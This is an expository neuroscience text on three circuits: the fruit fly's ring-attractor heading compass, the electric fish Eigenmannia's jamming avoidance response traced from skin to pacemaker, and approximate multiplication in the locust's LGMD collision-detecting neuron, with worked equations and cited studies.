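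In the bridge, surprisingly, the P-EN bumps trailed the E-PG bumps by about one glomerulus, equivalent to 45° in the ring, at the highest speeds measured. A simulation suggested that, because every neuron takes time to respond, P-EN neurons lag behind the E-PG neurons that drive them in the bridge, even though they lead the E-PG neurons in the ellipsoid body.

To test whether the P-EN neurons were necessary, the researchers gave them a mutant protein that blocks transmitter release above a certain temperature. At 31°C all the flies walked forwards faster. The E-PG bump became stronger in ordinary flies, but in flies with blocked P-EN neurons it stayed weak and moved only sporadically. The block probably wasn't complete, which may be why some of the bump remained.

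In *A Neuronal Circuit Architecture for Angular Integration in Drosophila* (Green, 2017), the other group did the converse experiment. They added a channel to P-EN neurons that let them activate the cells artificially. Activating the neurons shifted the heading signal in the direction expected from the wiring, and blocking them prevented the signal from following the fly's heading properly in the dark. The group also found two types of P-EN neurons. During a turn, the P-EN1 bump runs ahead of the E-PG bump and the P-EN2 bump trails behind it, which suggests that the two types matter at different stages of the turn.

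None of this proves that the bump sustains itself, because an outside signal could be holding it in place. *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (Kim, 2017) tested this in tethered flying flies by using light to activate E-PG neurons at a chosen position. The original bump disappeared, and the circuit maintained the artificial one after the light went off. If the circuit merely relayed a heading signal from elsewhere, the bump would have returned to its old position.

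### What electron microscopy confirmed

These studies all inferred the connections from cell shapes and indirect tests. *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor* (Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) traced selected neurons by hand through electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. It also measured which genes each cell type uses, which gives good clues about its transmitter and receptors.

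E-PG and P-EN1 neurons form the theory's central loop. E-PG neurons contact P-EN1 neurons directly in the bridge, and P-EN1 neurons make most of their ellipsoid body contacts onto E-PG neurons to one side. Other identified cells could supply the rest of what the theory needs.

| Job | Cells | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the bump | E-PG neurons | Acetylcholine |
| Move the bump | Left and right sets of P-EN neurons | Acetylcholine |
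| Suppress activity away from the bump | Δ7 neurons in the bridge | Glutamate |
| Inhibit the ring and tie it to landmarks | Ring neurons in the ellipsoid body | GABA |

Δ7 neurons receive signals from E-PG neurons across much of the bridge and inhibit the E-PG neurons in a single column. This inhibition probably acts through GluClα, a chloride channel that the motion-detecting T4 cells also use.

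Silencing the output of E-PG neurons showed that these cells help generate the bump. With their output blocked, the whole ellipsoid body brightened each time the fly turned, then dimmed again. If the neurons had only displayed a heading computed elsewhere, blocking their output would not have changed their own activity.

Ring neurons bring in the visual signals. Each one sends output all around the ellipsoid body, and some respond when a landmark appears in a particular part of the fly's view. For a landmark to fix the bump's position, such a neuron should inhibit every part of the ring except the place that matches the current heading. A landmark can stand in any compass direction, so the fly has to learn this match in each new place. Models usually assume that it does so through changes in the strengths of these synapses. Green found that flies associate landmarks with headings flexibly.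 However, in the part of the ring that Turner-Evans and colleagues traced in 2020, ring neurons made similar numbers of synapses everywhere. The learned match may be stored in the strength of the synapses rather than their number.

When the researchers blocked the cells that carry signals from the visual system to the ring neurons, the bump followed a visible stripe only about as well as it follows turns in the dark. This is clear evidence that the bump uses this pathway to follow what the fly sees. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* reports that when vision and self-motion disagree, the bump may partly follow the landmark, jump to a new position or become unstable.

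### What no model had predicted

The 2017 simulation had no connections among E-PG neurons, and only their loop with P-EN neurons sustained its bump. The electron microscope images revealed that E-PG neurons in the same wedge excite one another, as many other ring attractor models had assumed. E-PG neurons also send signals directly back to P-EN neurons within the ellipsoid body, forming tiny loops there in addition to the long one through the bridge. Δ7 neurons connect strongly to each other, and so do ring neurons. Turner-Evans and colleagues suggest that mutual inhibition among ring neurons keeps their total effect steady when the fly sees many things at once.

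Another cell type, P-EG, runs from the bridge to the ellipsoid body without an offset. Some modellers had therefore proposed that P-EG neurons excite the E-PG neurons that drive them, which would hold the bump in place. The images showed P-EG neurons contacting P-EN2 neurons instead, which in turn excite E-PG neurons. Silencing P-EN2 neurons almost abolished the bump in the dark, but the bump reappeared and followed the fly's heading when a stripe was visible. This indirect route therefore seems to matter for memory, while visual input can shape a bump without it.

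Simulations built on the wrong connections had still produced a stable bump that moved correctly. One of them, *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, appeared three years before the tracing. A model can therefore reproduce the activity with the wrong wiring, and the images were needed to reveal the error.

The map was still partial in 2020. The researchers could identify the source of about 60% of the inputs to their neurons in the bridge and ellipsoid body, and the destination of about 40% of the outputs. In 2021, *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* provided a fuller map of roughly 3,000 neurons in the central complex, the group of structures that includes the ellipsoid body and the bridge. This map adds several parallel routes by which signals from vision and the mechanical senses can reach the compass. It still leaves out gap junctions,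 through which current passes directly between cells, and signalling by neuropeptides, which is common in this region.

### Which cells do the inhibiting?

All versions of the theory need inhibition to keep a single bump, but they differ on whether that inhibition is uniform or strongest between neurons that prefer opposite headings. Kim's light experiment could distinguish these possibilities. If inhibition were strongest across the ring, creating a new bump directly opposite the old one should take more laser power than creating one 90° away. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reports that the same power worked at both distances. Vivek Jayaraman, who led the laboratory, summed up the simplest reading as "everything is inhibited by everything else."

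The activity of the Δ7 neurons peaks exactly opposite the E-PG bump, so they inhibit E-PG neurons most where the bump isn't. But they don't seem to be the main source of inhibition. If they were, blocking them should have let the bump spread or split. In the 2020 experiments, blocking them made the bump weaker and its movement erratic, but it stayed single and kept its width. Some other source of inhibition, most likely the ring neurons, must be able to confine it.

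The two findings are compatible if both cell types contribute. In the rate equation, evenly spread inhibition from ring neurons would be part of J_I, and opposite-side inhibition from Δ7 neurons would strengthen the cosine term J_E. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes that simulated networks with both sources of inhibition are more stable than networks with only one.

Recording more activity from the compass neurons (E-PGs) may not show how the circuit's neurons divide the work. *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* describes three kinds of network that respect constraints from the connectome and reproduce the observed E-PG activity. Their predictions differ for the inhibitory neurons, so experimenters will have to record from those neurons to tell the networks apart.

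### How can so few neurons represent any angle?

In theory, a bump can rest anywhere only if there are very many neurons. With only a few, theorists expected it to slide into a handful of preferred positions. The fly has 16 wedges to represent the whole circle. In the 2017 simulation, which had nine P-EN neurons on each side, the bump stuck in place whenever the fly turned more slowly than 15° per second.

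Noorman and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in real flies walking in darkness. A bump with preferred positions should drift to one of them whenever the fly stops, stay still during slow turns, and move at an uneven speed during fast ones. They saw no clear sign of any of this. When a fly paused, the bump usually stayed where it was, sometimes for several seconds, and it moved at a consistent speed all the way around the ring. Performance varied between flies, and the best performers are the relevant benchmark. The researchers note that walking on a ball with a fixed head may itself introduce errors.

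A ring of six neurons, 60° apart, shows how a small network can avoid the problem. Imagine a bump centred on ψ and nudge it slightly sideways. The nudge changes each active neuron's activity in proportion to sin(θ_j − ψ), and the connections return this change multiplied by

g = (J_E / N) Σ sin²(θ_j − ψ)

where the sum covers only the active neurons. If *g* is below 1, the change fades and the bump slides back. If *g* is above 1, the bump runs away from its starting point. The bump stays where the nudge left it only if *g* is exactly 1.

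With J_E = 3, a bump centred on a neuron has three active neurons, at −60°, 0° and 60° from its centre. The squared sines of these angles add up to 1.5, so *g* is 0.75. A bump midway between two neurons has four active neurons, at ±30° and ±90°. These squared sines add up to 2.5, so *g* is 1.25. The bump therefore leaves the midway positions and settles on one of the six neurons. Raising J_E to 4 makes *g* exactly 1 when three neurons are active. As the bump moves, one neuron switches on at its front just as another switches off at its back, so three are always active and the bump can rest at any angle.

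Noorman and colleagues prove that a ring of *N* neurons has *N* − 3 such values of J_E. For six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4. With cosine connections, four neurons are enough to store any angle.

A smaller ring needs more precise tuning, because the acceptable error in J_E is proportional to the number of neurons, and random noise moves its bump more easily. Nobody knows whether the fly's connections are tuned this finely. Noorman and colleagues suggest that the synapses between E-PG neurons might allow such tuning, and that cell properties missing from the equation might help to keep the bump still.

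Researchers can't yet settle the matter from the connectome. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares the compass circuit in maps of four flies' brains, along with alternative reconstructions of some of the same brains. The circuits had 409 to 434 neurons but from 15,440 to 28,942 connections. Changing how researchers reconstruct a brain can alter the map about as much as switching to a different fly. Synapse counts this uncertain are a poor guide to a strength that may need to be precise.

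### Compasses in other insects

Bees navigate much better than fruit flies but probably have a similarly small number of compass units, so the size of the ring doesn't seem to limit how well an insect finds its way. Other details of the circuit vary between insects. *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* describes counterparts of the fly's E-PG and P-EN neurons in the desert locust, but the locust has one bump that stretches along the entire bridge, while the fly has a copy on each side. The model therefore uses a different arrangement to move the bump.

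*The head direction circuit of two insect species* derives the effective circuits of two distantly related insects and finds that the circuits behave differently, although both work as ring attractors. In both insects, the P-EN neurons support the bump and also move it, as the equation for the offset copies allows, whereas theorists usually assign these two jobs to separate sets of neurons.

### From heading to steering

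Knowing its heading is useful to a fly only if it affects where the fly goes. In the 2020 experiments, each normal fly tended to keep a stripe at its own preferred angle, and held that preference across trials. When the researchers blocked E-PG neurons, Δ7 neurons or the visual pathway to the ring neurons, all the flies walked towards the stripe. They could still see it, but could no longer hold an arbitrary course. Green's work links the heading signal to steering more directly, because flies turned after he shifted the signal.

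To hold a course, the brain has to compare the heading *H* with a goal *G*. The offset trick that moves the bump could also do this. Suppose one group of output neurons is most active when the goal lies an angle δ to one side of the heading, and another when it lies δ to the other side. If their activities vary as cosines, their difference is

cos(H − G − δ) − cos(H − G + δ) = 2 sin δ · sin(H − G)

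The difference can serve as a steering command because it is zero when the fly faces its goal and its sign gives the direction of the error. It is also zero when the fly faces directly away from the goal, but then the slightest deviation produces a command that turns the fly further from that heading.

The connectome paper finds suitable offsets in the cells that carry signals out of the central complex. These cells combine the heading with other information in the fan-shaped body, a layered structure next to the ellipsoid body. *How the fly holds a single goal* (2026) places the goal signal there, in cells called FC2 neurons.

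The fan-shaped body may also work with directions other than the one the fly is facing, such as the direction in which the wind is pushing it. A bump shaped like a cosine can represent an arrow, whose angle is given by the bump's position and whose length is given by its height. Adding two such bumps gives the sum of the two arrows. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes PFNa neurons, which carry the left and right copies of the heading into the fan-shaped body with shifts of about 45° in opposite directions. The sum points along the heading when both copies are equally tall, and turns towards the taller copy when they differ, by up to about 45° if the other copy is absent. Inputs related to the fly's own motion may set those heights. The Δ7 neurons could also contribute, since the connectome suggests that they give the bump its cosine shape before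 it leaves the bridge.

These proposals are less certain than the account of the compass, because much of the evidence for them is wiring that could support the calculation. The output pathways run from the fan-shaped body and ellipsoid body to regions that feed descending neurons, whose axons carry commands to the motor centres for the legs and wings. Many of these pathways also send branches back into the central complex at each stage, so even the route out of the compass contains loops.

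## Can a whole behaviour be traced from sense organ to motor output?

The fly's heading signal becomes harder to trace the closer it gets to the legs. In *Eigenmannia*, a South American river fish, researchers have traced one behaviour from receptors in the skin to the organ that produces the response. Kramer (1993) reported "an almost complete chain of neuronal events" for certain electric signals.

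*Eigenmannia* has an electric organ that surrounds its body with a weak electric field. The field alternates in a nearly perfect sine wave, several hundred times a second, and each fish keeps to its own frequency. Nearby objects distort the field, and the fish locates them by detecting the distortions with receptors all over its skin. A neighbour with a similar frequency impairs this sense, because the combined field slowly strengthens and weakens, which masks the changes that objects cause.

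In 1963 Watanabe and Takeda reported that the fish lowers its frequency if its neighbour's is slightly higher and raises it if its neighbour's is slightly lower. This jamming avoidance response widens the gap between the two frequencies, which makes the interference fluctuate faster, and the fish's brain largely filters out fast, steady fluctuations. The response persists in immobilised fish, so researchers can measure it while recording from single neurons.

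### What the mixed signal contains

Suppose the fish discharges at 400 Hz and its neighbour at 404 Hz, and the neighbour's signal at one patch of skin is a fifth as strong as the fish's own. The patch receives

s(t) = cos(2π · 400t) + a cos(2π · 404t), where a = 0.2

The neighbour's wave gains a full cycle on the fish's every 250 milliseconds, which produces a beat of 4 Hz. Write φ for how far ahead the neighbour's wave has moved. The sum is still a wave of about 400 Hz, but its height and timing vary slowly:

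amplitude = √(1 + 2a cos φ + a²)

phase shift = arctan[a sin φ / (1 + a cos φ)]

The amplitude varies between 1.2 and 0.8, or 20% above and below that of the fish's own signal. The largest phase shift is arcsin 0.2, about 0.20 radians. A full cycle is 2π radians and lasts 2.5 milliseconds, so this shift makes the wave arrive up to 80 microseconds early or late.

| Time since the peak of the beat | Amplitude | Timing with neighbour at 404 Hz | Timing with neighbour at 396 Hz |
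|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.20 | On time | On time |
| 62.5 ms | 1.02, falling | 79 microseconds early | 79 microseconds late |
| 125 ms | 0.80 | On time | On time |
| 187.5 ms | 1.02, rising | 79 microseconds late | 79 microseconds early |

The amplitude follows the same course whether the neighbour's frequency is higher or lower, so the fish has to combine amplitude with timing to tell which way to shift its own frequency. If the neighbour's frequency is higher, the wave runs early while the amplitude falls and late while it rises. The reverse happens if it is lower. On a graph of amplitude against timing, each beat traces a loop that runs one way round for a higher neighbour and the other way for a lower one.

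Kramer (2001) disputes part of this account, arguing that timing is sufficient and that the fish doesn't seem to use amplitude. Timing alone does carry some information. In the example, the wave swings from early to late in 109 milliseconds and back in 141, and a neighbour at 396 Hz would reverse those durations. But the asymmetry shrinks as the neighbour's signal weakens. At a fiftieth of the fish's own strength, the durations are 123 and 127 milliseconds, and the fish responds to even weaker signals. This asymmetry would therefore be a poor cue for distant neighbours.

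### Why one patch of skin can't settle the matter

The fish needs a reference to tell whether a wave is early or late, but it does not compare the wave with its own pacemaker, the cluster of hindbrain neurons whose synchronised firing triggers each cycle of the discharge. Experimenters showed this by silencing the electric organ with curare, which blocks signals from nerve to muscle, and replacing the discharge with an artificial one. They added a second artificial signal to mimic a neighbour's discharge. The fish's response depended only on the difference between the two artificial signals, whatever the pacemaker's frequency.

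The fish compares the signals at different patches of its skin. Its own electric field stimulates the whole skin fairly evenly because the source is inside the body. A neighbour's field crosses the body from outside and affects some patches much more than others. Kawasaki's *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response* (1996) reports that the response disappears when experimenters remove the timing differences between body areas.

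An idealised calculation with two patches shows the difficulty. Let the neighbour's relative strength be *a* at patch A and *b* at patch B, both small. When the neighbour is higher, the amplitude at A changes at a rate proportional to −a sin φ, while A's wave leads B's by (a − b) sin φ. Multiplying the two and averaging over a beat gives a verdict for each patch:

verdict at A ∝ −a(a − b) · Df

verdict at B ∝ −b(b − a) · Df

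Df is the neighbour's frequency minus the fish's own, and a negative result means that the neighbour's frequency is higher. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the factor a(a − b) for patch A is 0.03, so A gives the correct sign. The factor b(b − a) for patch B is −0.0075, so B gives the wrong sign. If the neighbour moves so that its field is stronger at B, then B gives the correct sign and A the wrong one.

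Adding the two patches' results gives −(a − b)² · Df, which has the correct sign whenever the neighbour affects the patches differently, because the square is then positive. Each additional pair of patches contributes another squared term. Kawasaki describes a similar rule, in which the fish weights each local result by the size of the local amplitude change and sums the results over its body.

Heiligenberg, Baker and Matsubara (1978), in *The Jamming Avoidance Response in Eigenmannia revisited*, called this arrangement a "neuronal democracy". Walter Heiligenberg, who led much of this research, compared the cells to members of a parliament who cast conflicting votes, with the fish's behaviour following the majority. Some cells always vote the wrong way, and votes from patches with larger amplitude changes count for more.

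### From the skin to the electric organ

Two kinds of receptor carry the information. P-type receptors fire more often when the local signal is stronger. T-type receptors mark the signal's timing by firing one spike per cycle, locked to the signal's zero crossing.

P-type and T-type fibres both send their axons to the electrosensory lateral line lobe in the hindbrain, which contains several maps of the body surface. The amplitude signal splits there, much as the brightness signal does in the fly. E-cells respond when amplitude rises. P-type fibres act on I-cells through inhibitory neurons, so I-cells respond when amplitude falls. The timing signal goes to spherical cells, each of which collects input from T-type fibres in one patch of skin. A spike that arrives out of step with its neighbours fails to trigger the cell, so outliers are filtered out.

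The comparison between patches of skin takes place in the midbrain, in one layer of the torus semicircularis. Each small cell in this layer receives spikes from one patch at its dendrites and spikes from a second patch at its cell body. The second input arrives through a giant cell, whose axon spreads widely across the layer. The small cell's firing rate depends on the interval between the two inputs, so it compares timing between two patches of skin roughly as the owl's nucleus laminaris compares timing between the two ears.

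Neighbouring layers carry the amplitude signals. All the layers map the body in the same arrangement, so short connections straight across them can combine the amplitude and timing of one patch. Heiligenberg and Rose (1985), in *Phase and amplitude computations in the midbrain of an electric fish*, recorded from inside midbrain cells involved in the response. Some midbrain cells fire for one combination, such as a rise in amplitude with an early wave, and therefore prefer one sign of Df. Turning the neighbour's field can reverse a cell's preference, as expected from the two-patch calculation.

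The next stage is the nucleus electrosensorius in the diencephalon, a region further forward in the brain. Its cells seem to pool signals from many midbrain cells, and their preference for one sign of the frequency difference no longer reverses. They still aren't entirely reliable, since a cell that prefers neighbours 2 to 8 Hz higher may fire more for one 5 Hz lower than for one 20 Hz higher. The nucleus has no obvious map of the body, but it is organized by action. Stimulating one part raises the fish's frequency, and stimulating another lowers it. Destroying either part on both sides of the brain abolishes its half of the response.

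Single cells in the prepacemaker nucleus, which connects to the pacemaker, reflect the result of the vote. Each small cell fires faster when the neighbour's frequency is lower than the fish's own and slower when it is higher, and the direction of the neighbour's field hardly affects its response. Many of these cells are as sensitive to weak signals as the whole fish.

Pooling also explains the fish's fine timing. The timing of spikes from a T-type fibre varies by about 30 microseconds, yet the fish can respond to timing differences of less than 0.5 microseconds. If the errors were independent, averaging *n* spikes would divide the error by √n, so reducing it from 30 microseconds to 0.5 would take 3,600 spikes. At 400 Hz, nine fibres fire that many in a second. Recordings show that the error falls to about a third of its original size by the midbrain timing layer. The fish also performs best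 only when a large area of its skin is exposed to the neighbour's signal, as pooling would require.

The account has one important gap. When Kawasaki reviewed the evidence in 1996, researchers knew that the brain combines the results from across the body but hadn't worked out the neural mechanism.

### A second motor pathway

In the late 1980s, a single group of prepacemaker cells seemed to control the last step, speeding up the pacemaker by firing more and slowing it down by firing less. *The jamming avoidance response in Eigenmannia is controlled by two separate motor pathways* (Metzner, 1993) revised this account.

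The fish raises its frequency when one part of the nucleus electrosensorius excites the prepacemaker nucleus, which speeds up the pacemaker. It lowers its frequency when another part inhibits the sublemniscal prepacemaker nucleus, whose continuously active cells help keep the pacemaker's frequency up. Lesions of the prepacemaker nucleus eliminate the increases, and lesions of the sublemniscal nucleus eliminate the decreases. The revision did not change the sensory side of the account, but it showed that a cell's activity can closely match a behaviour without the cell controlling all of it.

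Related fish use similar neural circuits differently. When a neighbour jams it, *Apteronotus* only raises its frequency, using the sublemniscal pathway that *Eigenmannia* uses to lower its own. *Motor control of the jamming avoidance response of Apteronotus leptorhynchus* attributes such differences to the connections between the electrosensory system and the pacemaker. *Sternopygus* has no jamming avoidance response, yet its nucleus electrosensorius contains cells that distinguish neighbours with higher frequencies from those with lower ones. Stimulating that nucleus doesn't change the fish's frequency. *Sternopygus* seems to have the sensory calculation without the link to the motor system, which suggests that the calculation served other purposes before it was used for jamming avoidance.

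The African fish *Gymnarchus* evolved its electric sense independently, but Kawasaki found that it follows the same computational rules as *Eigenmannia*. Without using its pacemaker's signal as a reference, it combines amplitude with timing, compares signals from different patches of skin and adds up the results. *Gymnarchus* compares timing in the hindbrain and *Eigenmannia* does so in the midbrain, though the two circuits look very similar. In Marr's terms, the two fish use the same algorithm but implement it somewhat differently.

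### Describing the response as it unfolds

By 2013 researchers had studied the jamming avoidance response at every level from the whole animal to its ion channels, but they still had no compact equation for how the fish's frequency changes from moment to moment. Such an equation is difficult to find because the response is unstable. A fish whose frequency exactly matches its neighbour's has no beat to respond to, but the slightest difference makes it shift its frequency away from the neighbour's, which increases the difference.

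A team of engineers and biologists solved this by making the artificial neighbour react to the fish. Let *y* be the distance of the fish's frequency from its resting value, and *u* the neighbour's distance from the same value. The researchers set *u* to twice *y*. If the fish drifted up by 1 Hz, the neighbour moved up by 2 Hz and so pushed it back down. They could then nudge the fish's frequency in controlled ways and measure its response. Near the resting frequency, one equation fitted five fish:

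dy/dt = −0.24y + 0.38(y − u)

Frequencies are in hertz and time is in seconds. The first term pulls the fish's frequency back to its resting value, and the second, which acts after a delay of 57 milliseconds, pushes it away from the neighbour's frequency. If we ignore the delay, a neighbour that stays at *u* = 0 gives dy/dt = 0.14y, so a small deviation grows about 2.7-fold every 7 seconds. With *u* = 2y, dy/dt = −0.62y, and the deviation dies away.

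To describe larger shifts, the researchers held the difference in frequency between the fish and its neighbour constant and waited for the fish's frequency to settle. They repeated this in two more fish and obtained a curve showing how strongly the neighbour pushes the fish's frequency at each difference. The resulting model predicts that, for some neighbour frequencies close to the fish's resting frequency, the fish has two stable frequencies, one above the neighbour's and one below. If an artificial neighbour's frequency starts far below the fish's and slowly rises, it should push the fish's frequency up until the upper stable frequency disappears. The fish's frequency should then drop below the neighbour's.

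The fish did this, although they switched later than predicted when the neighbour's frequency approached from above. Watanabe and Takeda had described a similar effect fifty years earlier. The model doesn't identify any cells, so it complements the map of the pathway. It suggests that the push should come from the electrosensory regions and the pull back to the resting frequency from the motor end, in the prepacemaker or pacemaker nucleus.

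### Other behaviours that use the same circuit

*The Jamming Avoidance Response (JAR) of the electric fish, Eigenmannia* reports that the jamming avoidance response uses the same hindbrain and midbrain networks as social communication and object detection. The pathways separate in the diencephalon, which has stations dedicated to a single behaviour. A midbrain cell that responds to a combination of amplitude and timing may be responding to a neighbour or to a passing object. It would therefore be a mistake to call it a jamming avoidance cell, just as it is a mistake to look for *Donkey Kong* transistors in a microprocessor.

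The motor circuitry is also shared with other behaviours. Part of the prepacemaker nucleus produces chirps, brief upward sweeps in frequency that the fish use as social signals. In *A JAR of Chirps*, Field, Petersen and colleagues (2019) argue from work on another South American electric fish that a chirp can also serve as a jamming avoidance response, because the sudden change in frequency alters how the timing of one fish's wave shifts relative to the other's.

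Groups of three or more fish revealed a response that the original account hadn't covered. Suppose a fish at 400 Hz has neighbours at 440 and 364 Hz. Each neighbour produces a beat too fast to trigger jamming avoidance, but the two beats, at 40 and 36 Hz, drift in and out of step four times a second. *Beyond the Jamming Avoidance Response* (2012) found that *Eigenmannia* shifts its frequency in response to this slower pattern, called a social envelope. In 99% of trials, the direction of the shift matched a simple mathematical prediction, and the shift generally made the envelope faster. Dropping to 399 Hz, for example, would change the beats to 41 and 35 Hz and raise the envelope to 6 Hz. Adding together the ordinary jamming avoidance responses to each neighbour didn't predict the direction.

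Laboratory fish usually sit in a tube or other restraint while an artificial neighbour's signal plays, and they reliably shift their own frequency when the difference is small. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that free-living *Eigenmannia*, by contrast, sometimes keep small differences for sustained periods. The circuit explains the laboratory response to jamming, but not yet why wild fish sometimes tolerate it.

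## Can a single neuron multiply?

Neurons mostly add their inputs, but the fly's motion detectors and the owl's map of space both seem to require multiplication. The fly's T4 cells approximate multiplication through release from inhibition. A neuron in the locust appears to multiply by a different method, which physiologists have studied closely, and they debate each step.

The cell is the lobula giant movement detector (LGMD), which fires vigorously when an object approaches on a collision course. Every locust has one on each side of its brain, and researchers can identify the same cell in each animal. Each LGMD spike triggers one spike in a second neuron, the descending contralateral movement detector (DCMD), whose thick axon runs to the motor centres for the legs and wings. Researchers can therefore count the LGMD's spikes by placing an electrode against the nerve cord.

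### An angle that stays the same

Suppose a square of half-width *l* approaches the eye at a constant speed *v*. When a time *s* remains before the collision, the square fills an angle θ of the animal's view, and the angle grows at a rate θ':

θ = 2 arctan(R/s) and θ' = 2R/(s² + R²), where R = l/v

Only the ratio *R* matters. A square 12 cm wide approaching at 2 metres per second and one 24 cm wide approaching at 4 metres per second both have an *R* of 30 milliseconds, so they produce identical images on the eye.

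*Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron* (1995) proposed that the cell's firing rate follows a product of the two quantities:

firing rate at time t ∝ θ'(t − δ) · exp(−α · θ(t − δ))

Here δ is a fixed delay and α sets how strongly the object's size suppresses firing. The table shows the product for *R* = 30 milliseconds and α = 4.7.

| Time to collision | Angle θ | Growth θ' (degrees per second) | Product, as a share of its peak |
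|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 9° | 21 | 46% |
| 250 ms | 14° | 54 | 77% |
| 141 ms | 24° | 165 | 100% |
| 60 ms | 53° | 764 | 42% |
| 30 ms | 90° | 1,910 | 5% |

The image expands ever faster, but the exponential term eventually shrinks faster still. To find the peak, set the derivative of the product to zero, which gives θ'' = α(θ')². For an approaching object, differentiating θ' gives θ'' = (s/R)(θ')². The two agree when *s* = α*R*, and at that moment

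tan(θ/2) = R/s = 1/α, so θ = 2 arctan(1/α)

The image angle at which the product peaks does not depend on *R*, so it is the same for objects of any size and speed. For α = 4.7, it is 24°. The firing rate peaks δ later, at α*R* − δ before the collision.

Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent tested this in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron* (1999) by showing locusts dark squares that grew on a screen as if approaching, with *R* between 5 and 50 milliseconds. In each of 15 neurons, the time of peak firing plotted against *R* fell close to a straight line (correlations of 0.98 to 1.0). For one neuron, the slope α was 4.7 and the delay δ was 27 milliseconds, so its peak should come 208 milliseconds before the collision for *R* = 50, 20 milliseconds before it for *R* = 10, and just after it for *R* = 5. The recorded peaks came 27 ± 3 milliseconds after the image reached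 24 ± 1.5°. Other neurons had threshold angles between 15° and 40°.

The main finding is that the recorded peaks fall on a straight line. Because α is the slope of that line, the agreement at 24° is not independent evidence for the model. The line stayed the same when the researchers dimmed the background to a quarter of its brightness or warmed the locusts by about 10°C. Reducing the contrast cut the number of spikes without shifting the peak.

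Rind, Simmons and others suspected that the firing declined only because of the monitor used in the 1995 experiments. It redrew its image 72 times a second, so late in an approach the edges jumped more than 3° between frames, and the eye might no longer have registered such jumps as motion. Gabbiani and colleagues therefore used a monitor that redrew 200 times a second. For *R* = 25 milliseconds, the jumps averaged 0.6° when the image reached the threshold angle. Slowing this monitor to 67 frames a second did not change the timing of the peak in three of five animals, and moved it slightly earlier in one and slightly later in another. The monitor's refresh rate is thus unlikely to explain the decline in firing.

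The model fits the full course of the response less well than it fits the peak. If the model were complete, the same curve would convert the product into a firing rate for every approach, but the curve was steeper for large or slow objects. When objects were small or fast, firing died away more slowly than it built up. For the two smallest values of *R*, the model did not fit the whole response in any of the 15 neurons.

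### Multiplying with logarithms

A neuron could produce this product without any special machinery for multiplying, because

θ' · exp(−αθ) = exp(log θ' − αθ)

Gabbiani and colleagues proposed that excitation carries the logarithm of θ', inhibition carries θ, and the dendrites subtract the second from the first. The conversion of voltage into spikes then acts as the exponential. On this account, doubling the speed of the image's edges always adds the same amount to the voltage, and the exponential turns that fixed increase into a doubling of the firing rate.

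The cell's shape suits the scheme. Its largest set of dendrites, a broad fan, receives excitation from cells that respond to movement in small parts of the scene. Two smaller sets receive inhibition that depends on the object's size. In 2018 Wang, Dewell and colleagues traced such inhibition to a small group of neurons that each respond to a wide area of the scene.

But the interaction between speed and size could happen before the signals reach the LGMD. The excitatory fibres inhibit one another, and this lateral inhibition also weakens the response to large moving patterns. *Multiplication and stimulus invariance in a looming-sensitive neuron* (Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues, 2004) describes experiments that separated lateral inhibition from the inhibition onto the LGMD. The researchers added stripes that drifted slowly outwards behind the approaching square, which mainly engages lateral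 inhibition. This reduced the firing early in the approach but had almost no effect once the square exceeded about 23°. A fast pattern lasting 50 milliseconds, which engages the inhibition onto the LGMD, cut the firing even when the cell was highly active.

Gabbiani and colleagues then injected picrotoxin, which blocks inhibition by GABA, close to the LGMD's dendrites. The peak firing rate almost doubled, and the response came later and lasted longer. The drug began to affect the response when the square reached about 23° on average, close to the angle at which lateral inhibition lost its influence. They concluded that the multiplication most likely happens inside the LGMD. This assumes that lateral inhibition doesn't use GABA, which they thought likely but had not confirmed.

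The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the model. At 24°, the inhibitory factor exp(−αθ) is 0.14, so removing it completely should make the product seven times larger. The effect may have been smaller because the firing rate was already near its maximum or because the drug left some of the inhibition intact.

The exponential step was the easiest to measure directly. The researchers recorded the voltage near the place where the LGMD's spikes start, smoothed out the spikes, and plotted the firing rate against the remaining voltage. In seven of ten neurons, the rate grew as the third power of the voltage rather than exponentially. If the growth were exponential, each extra millivolt would multiply the rate by the same factor. With a third power, going from 4 to 5 millivolts above rest multiplies the rate by 1.95, but going from 8 to 9 multiplies it by only 1.42. The LGMD therefore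 seems to multiply approximately, unless some of the exponentiation happens earlier in the cell.

### Where the logarithm comes from

In the original proposal, neurons before the LGMD take the logarithm of the edge's speed. *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree* (Jones and Gabbiani, 2012) places this step in the LGMD's own excitatory dendrites, which would put all the main operations inside one cell.

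A passive membrane illustrates how dendrites could do this. With *E* at 60 millivolts, as in the T4 example, an excitatory conductance equal to a quarter of the leak raises the voltage by 12 millivolts. Successive doublings of the conductance bring the rise to 20, 30, 40 and 48 millivolts. The steps are nearly equal, so the voltage roughly follows the logarithm of the input over this sixteenfold range. The LGMD shows evidence of such compression. When the 2004 group moved several small discs at once in different parts of a locust's view, the cell's response was much smaller than the sum of its responses to each disc alone.

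The excitatory dendrites do more than compress. *Fine and distributed subcellular retinotopy of excitatory inputs to the dendritic tree* (Zhu and Gabbiani, 2016) reports that the inputs form a fine map of the scene across the branches. *Synchronized neural input shapes stimulus selectivity in a collision-detecting neuron* (Jones and Gabbiani, 2010) had found that their timing also matters. *Contrast polarity-specific mapping improves efficiency of neuronal computation for collision detection* (Dewell, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the inputs for darkening arrive on separate outer branches. Channels in the membrane then help the cell distinguish a solid approaching object from an image whose parts don't fit together. Excitation therefore depends on the pattern of the image as well as the speed of its edges, so a formula that contains only θ and θ' can't describe the response to every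 pattern.

### Could something else explain the same data?

Other formulas also predict a constant threshold angle, because any quantity that always rises and falls with the product peaks at the same moment. The voltage log θ' − αθ is one such quantity, so a cell that subtracted without exponentiating would have the same threshold angle. Only the shape of the response can show whether the exponential step happens.

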